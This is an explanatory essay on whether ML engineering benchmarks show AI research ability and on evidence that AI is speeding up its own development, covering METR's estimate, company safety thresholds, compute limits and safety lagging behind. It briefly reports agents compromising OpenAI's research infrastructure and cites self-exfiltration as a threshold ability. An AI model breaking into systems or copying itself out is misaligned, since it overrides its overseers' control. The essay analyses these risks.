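The most impressive inventions have come from mathematics. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, quotes an account of Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The ML tests therefore don't show that models cannot have original ideas. However, the hypothesis was already famous, and a computer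 could check the answer. METR warns that even a result from a generic prompt can depend on unseen human expertise in choosing the problem and verifying the solution.

Speedruns have the same two advantages, a fixed goal and a reliable check. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had neither an automatic score nor a good sense of when their evidence was sufficient. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI contributions to AI R&D are biased towards successes, so successes may look more common than they are.

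### Necessary, sufficient or suggestive

An agent that does empirical AI research alone needs engineering skill, because it has to run experiments to test its ideas. But a low MLE-bench score doesn't rule out research ability. A capable model can score badly because of its scaffold, and a model that is poor at engineering could still suggest ideas for people to carry out.

A high score is also not sufficient to show research ability. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research projects but answered neither research question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better at Kaggle than at devising methods. High scores are therefore suggestive evidence that an agent can carry out a research plan, but little evidence about whether it can make a good plan or recognize when the plan has failed. This assessment could change soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model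 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Whether Chan and his co-authors were right depends partly on what they meant by "execute". The evidence from 2026 supports them if they meant that a model could work through an open-ended project from start to finish, but the evidence so far is mostly against them if they meant that it would produce research experts would accept.

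Their larger argument may not need the stronger claim, because it concerns agents that improve training code, and much of that work has a clear measure of success, such as training time. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known metric. Most researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected AI that could solve the engineering tests of the time to speed up AI R&D significantly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI has already automated a major part of the work, because most people at leading labs now code entirely through AI systems.

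## From research ability to AI that speeds up its own development

Agents could do most of the coding at an AI company without its models improving much faster. Chan and his co-authors' third premise holds only if agents raise the overall pace of progress, and their fourth holds only if safety, security and understanding fail to keep up.

### Assistance, automation and compounding

In recursive improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The term covers projects that people run with AI assistance on certain parts, such as debugging. It also covers automated research, in which AI chooses the experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next as well. Gains compound only if each new system makes research faster than its predecessor did.

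Suppose a company needs a year to develop each generation of models. If AI doubles the company's speed once, each generation takes six months, and ten generations take five years. If every generation doubles the speed again, the generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and all ten take less than a year. But improvements may become harder to find. If each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every generation takes six months.

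In the MLE-bench ethics statement, Chan and colleagues describe agents doing open-ended research well enough to improve their own training code. That implies a loop, but they don't claim that each round would be faster than the last. Starace and colleagues come closer to that claim in PaperBench's impact statement, where they imagine models improving techniques "iteratively", but they don't claim that the speed-up would keep growing either.

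Even without compounding, safety research would fall behind if AI permanently tripled the pace of capabilities research and did nothing for safety. Compounding would leave much less time to notice and respond.

### Why faster coding may not mean much faster research

Imagine a research project that takes 12 months, half of it spent writing code and half on everything else. If an agent makes the coding instant and the rest stays the same, the project takes six months. It goes only twice as fast, however good the agent is at coding. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

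$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

An agent that codes ten times as fast would cut the same project to 6.6 months, making it about 1.8 times as fast. To make the project five times as fast, AI would have to remove at least 80% of the original time.

OpenAI has seen signs of such bottlenecks in its own work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa describes something similar in product development, where faster coding let their team test more ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

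The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. When code takes little effort to write, researchers can reorganize a project around that, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of debating which one to run. The speedup limit given by the formula also rises if agents learn to do the remaining tasks. The formula still shows why a medal rate can't be converted into a rate of AI progress without knowing how researchers spend the rest of their time.

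### How the scores were meant to guide decisions

Chan and his colleagues designed their benchmarks partly for company safety policies. In both papers, they propose using the benchmarks to measure "model autonomy" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and comparable abilities in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither paper gives a score at which a company should act.

The framework's December 2023 version rated models from low to critical in each category. A model reached "high" on autonomy if it could do open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production codebase, where those tasks would be a significant step towards self-improvement. The abilities that made a model "critical" included copying itself out of OpenAI's systems and doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to use computing power twice as efficiently. OpenAI committed to releasing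 only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to continuing development only of those that rated high or lower.

This probably explains why Chan and colleagues wrote that a high-scoring model could likely execute "open-ended ML tasks", since the phrase closely matches the wording for a high rating. But a Kaggle contest is much simpler than a production codebase, where an agent has to work with a lot of other people's code.

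In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its model autonomy category with one called "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the high threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The critical threshold is fully automated AI R&D. Signs of it would be a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI has to strengthen its security at the high threshold, and at the critical threshold it has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

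These thresholds depend mostly on how much AI changes the company's research, so a benchmark can provide only indirect evidence. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible critical hacking abilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it added requirements for safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and for reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

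Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses a more direct test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a similar first threshold for ML R&D, and its example was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress.

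OpenAI used Chan's benchmarks for their intended purpose. It reported MLE-bench results under model autonomy in its 2024 system card for o1, the safety report published with the model. In the later card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI lists both benchmarks under AI self-improvement, but in shortened forms with 30 competitions and ten papers. With so few competitions, one extra medal in a single run raises the score by more than three points, and the results aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

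The same section of that card has two tests drawn from OpenAI's own work. One measures whether models can reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made, and the other uses problems that had delayed major projects by at least a day. Both are closer to what the 2025 thresholds describe, but outsiders can't run them.

### What happens inside the companies

By 2026, companies had begun to directly measure AI's effect on their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies.

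OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), as Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

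These are real tasks in OpenAI's codebase, so an agent can't have memorized them from a public dataset. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder problems as the agents improve, the rise understates progress, and if they learn which tasks suit agents, the rise may overstate progress. Grading is also uncertain. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether sessions succeeded and left out those with unclear outcomes. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

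By other measures, too, AI has become a large part of the work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours, though an agent may accomplish much more or much less in eight hours than a person does. The number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown.

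OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged ideas and decided whether to scale up a system. In the terms used above, this is extensive assistance with some automated parts, but not automated research.

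### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of those figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

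METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

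Scores can rise faster without AI doing the research. Epoch AI had already found that several measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models learn well from tasks whose answers a computer can check, so benchmarks made of such tasks may make the acceleration look more general than it is. When Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, made an unusually large jump, Anthropic credited human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it had interviewed the people responsible and that they had received no significant help from AI.

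METR therefore had to estimate AI's share separately. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

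Even a well-supported doubling in the pace of growth would not show that the gains compound, because a one-time improvement in tools could have the same effect. Researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as they use each new model in their work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which leaves compounding possible. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds a similarly short timeline worrying but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Both extrapolations extend a trend that is only about a year old.

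Measures like METR's also come late. As METR pointed out in July, researchers can see faster progress in capabilities only once a model has those capabilities. A benchmark of engineering skill can give an earlier signal, though a much less direct one.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to base a decision on these measurements. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that people may use AI for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done, so more output may not mean proportionally more progress.

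Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately estimated the speed-up at just below twofold and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. With estimates this close to two, small choices in the analysis could decide whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

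METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

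If a threshold includes expected progress, a company can act before a speed-up has fully arrived. Chan and his co-authors give the same reason for measuring early. But outsiders can verify a forecast less easily than an observed result, and they lack the information the company used to make it. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the company takes rapid acceleration seriously, but weaker evidence that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

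### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If agents produce ten times as many promising changes to a training method but the company can test only as many as before, most of them will have to wait. This could prevent AI's contributions to its own development from compounding, even if agents became excellent researchers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on research labour *L*, whether human or AI, and on *C*, the computing power available for research:

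$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

If AI quadruples the labour while computing power stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If computing power also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. Extra labour always helps in this model, unlike in the project with a fixed six months of other work. But each increase helps less unless computing power grows too.

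Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. The disagreement is partly about accounting. If Anthropic expanded its computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused some of the acceleration that came from the added computing power. The distinction still matters for policy because it suggests that limiting computing power for research could slow the feedback loop.

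Evidence on algorithms suggests the opposite. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company can therefore make large gains through better algorithms, without ever-larger training runs, and automated researchers would look for such algorithms.

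This only partly answers the objection, because discovering an algorithm can take many experiments, even if training the final model takes relatively little compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the compute that some of those experiments need. Whether that would sustain compounding depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models, which is unclear from the public evidence.

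### Whether safety keeps pace

The fourth premise compares how quickly AI capabilities are improving with how quickly people are getting better at understanding, securing or aligning the models. METR's estimate covers the first rate, but there is no equivalent figure for the second.

OpenAI gives some support to the premise in its September report. It writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive improvement safely and "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Security had fallen behind capabilities, at least for a time, since the stronger controls came after the agents had broken in.

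The pause also shows that a company can slow down when it finds a problem, although slowing one model does not necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher would also do safety research, the benefit Chan and his co-authors had described. This would protect against the risk only if safety work gained at least as much as capabilities work. That may be difficult, because agents do best when a task has a clear measure of success, and it is often hard to tell whether a model is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not seem to be relying on that hope. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own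 work* that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.
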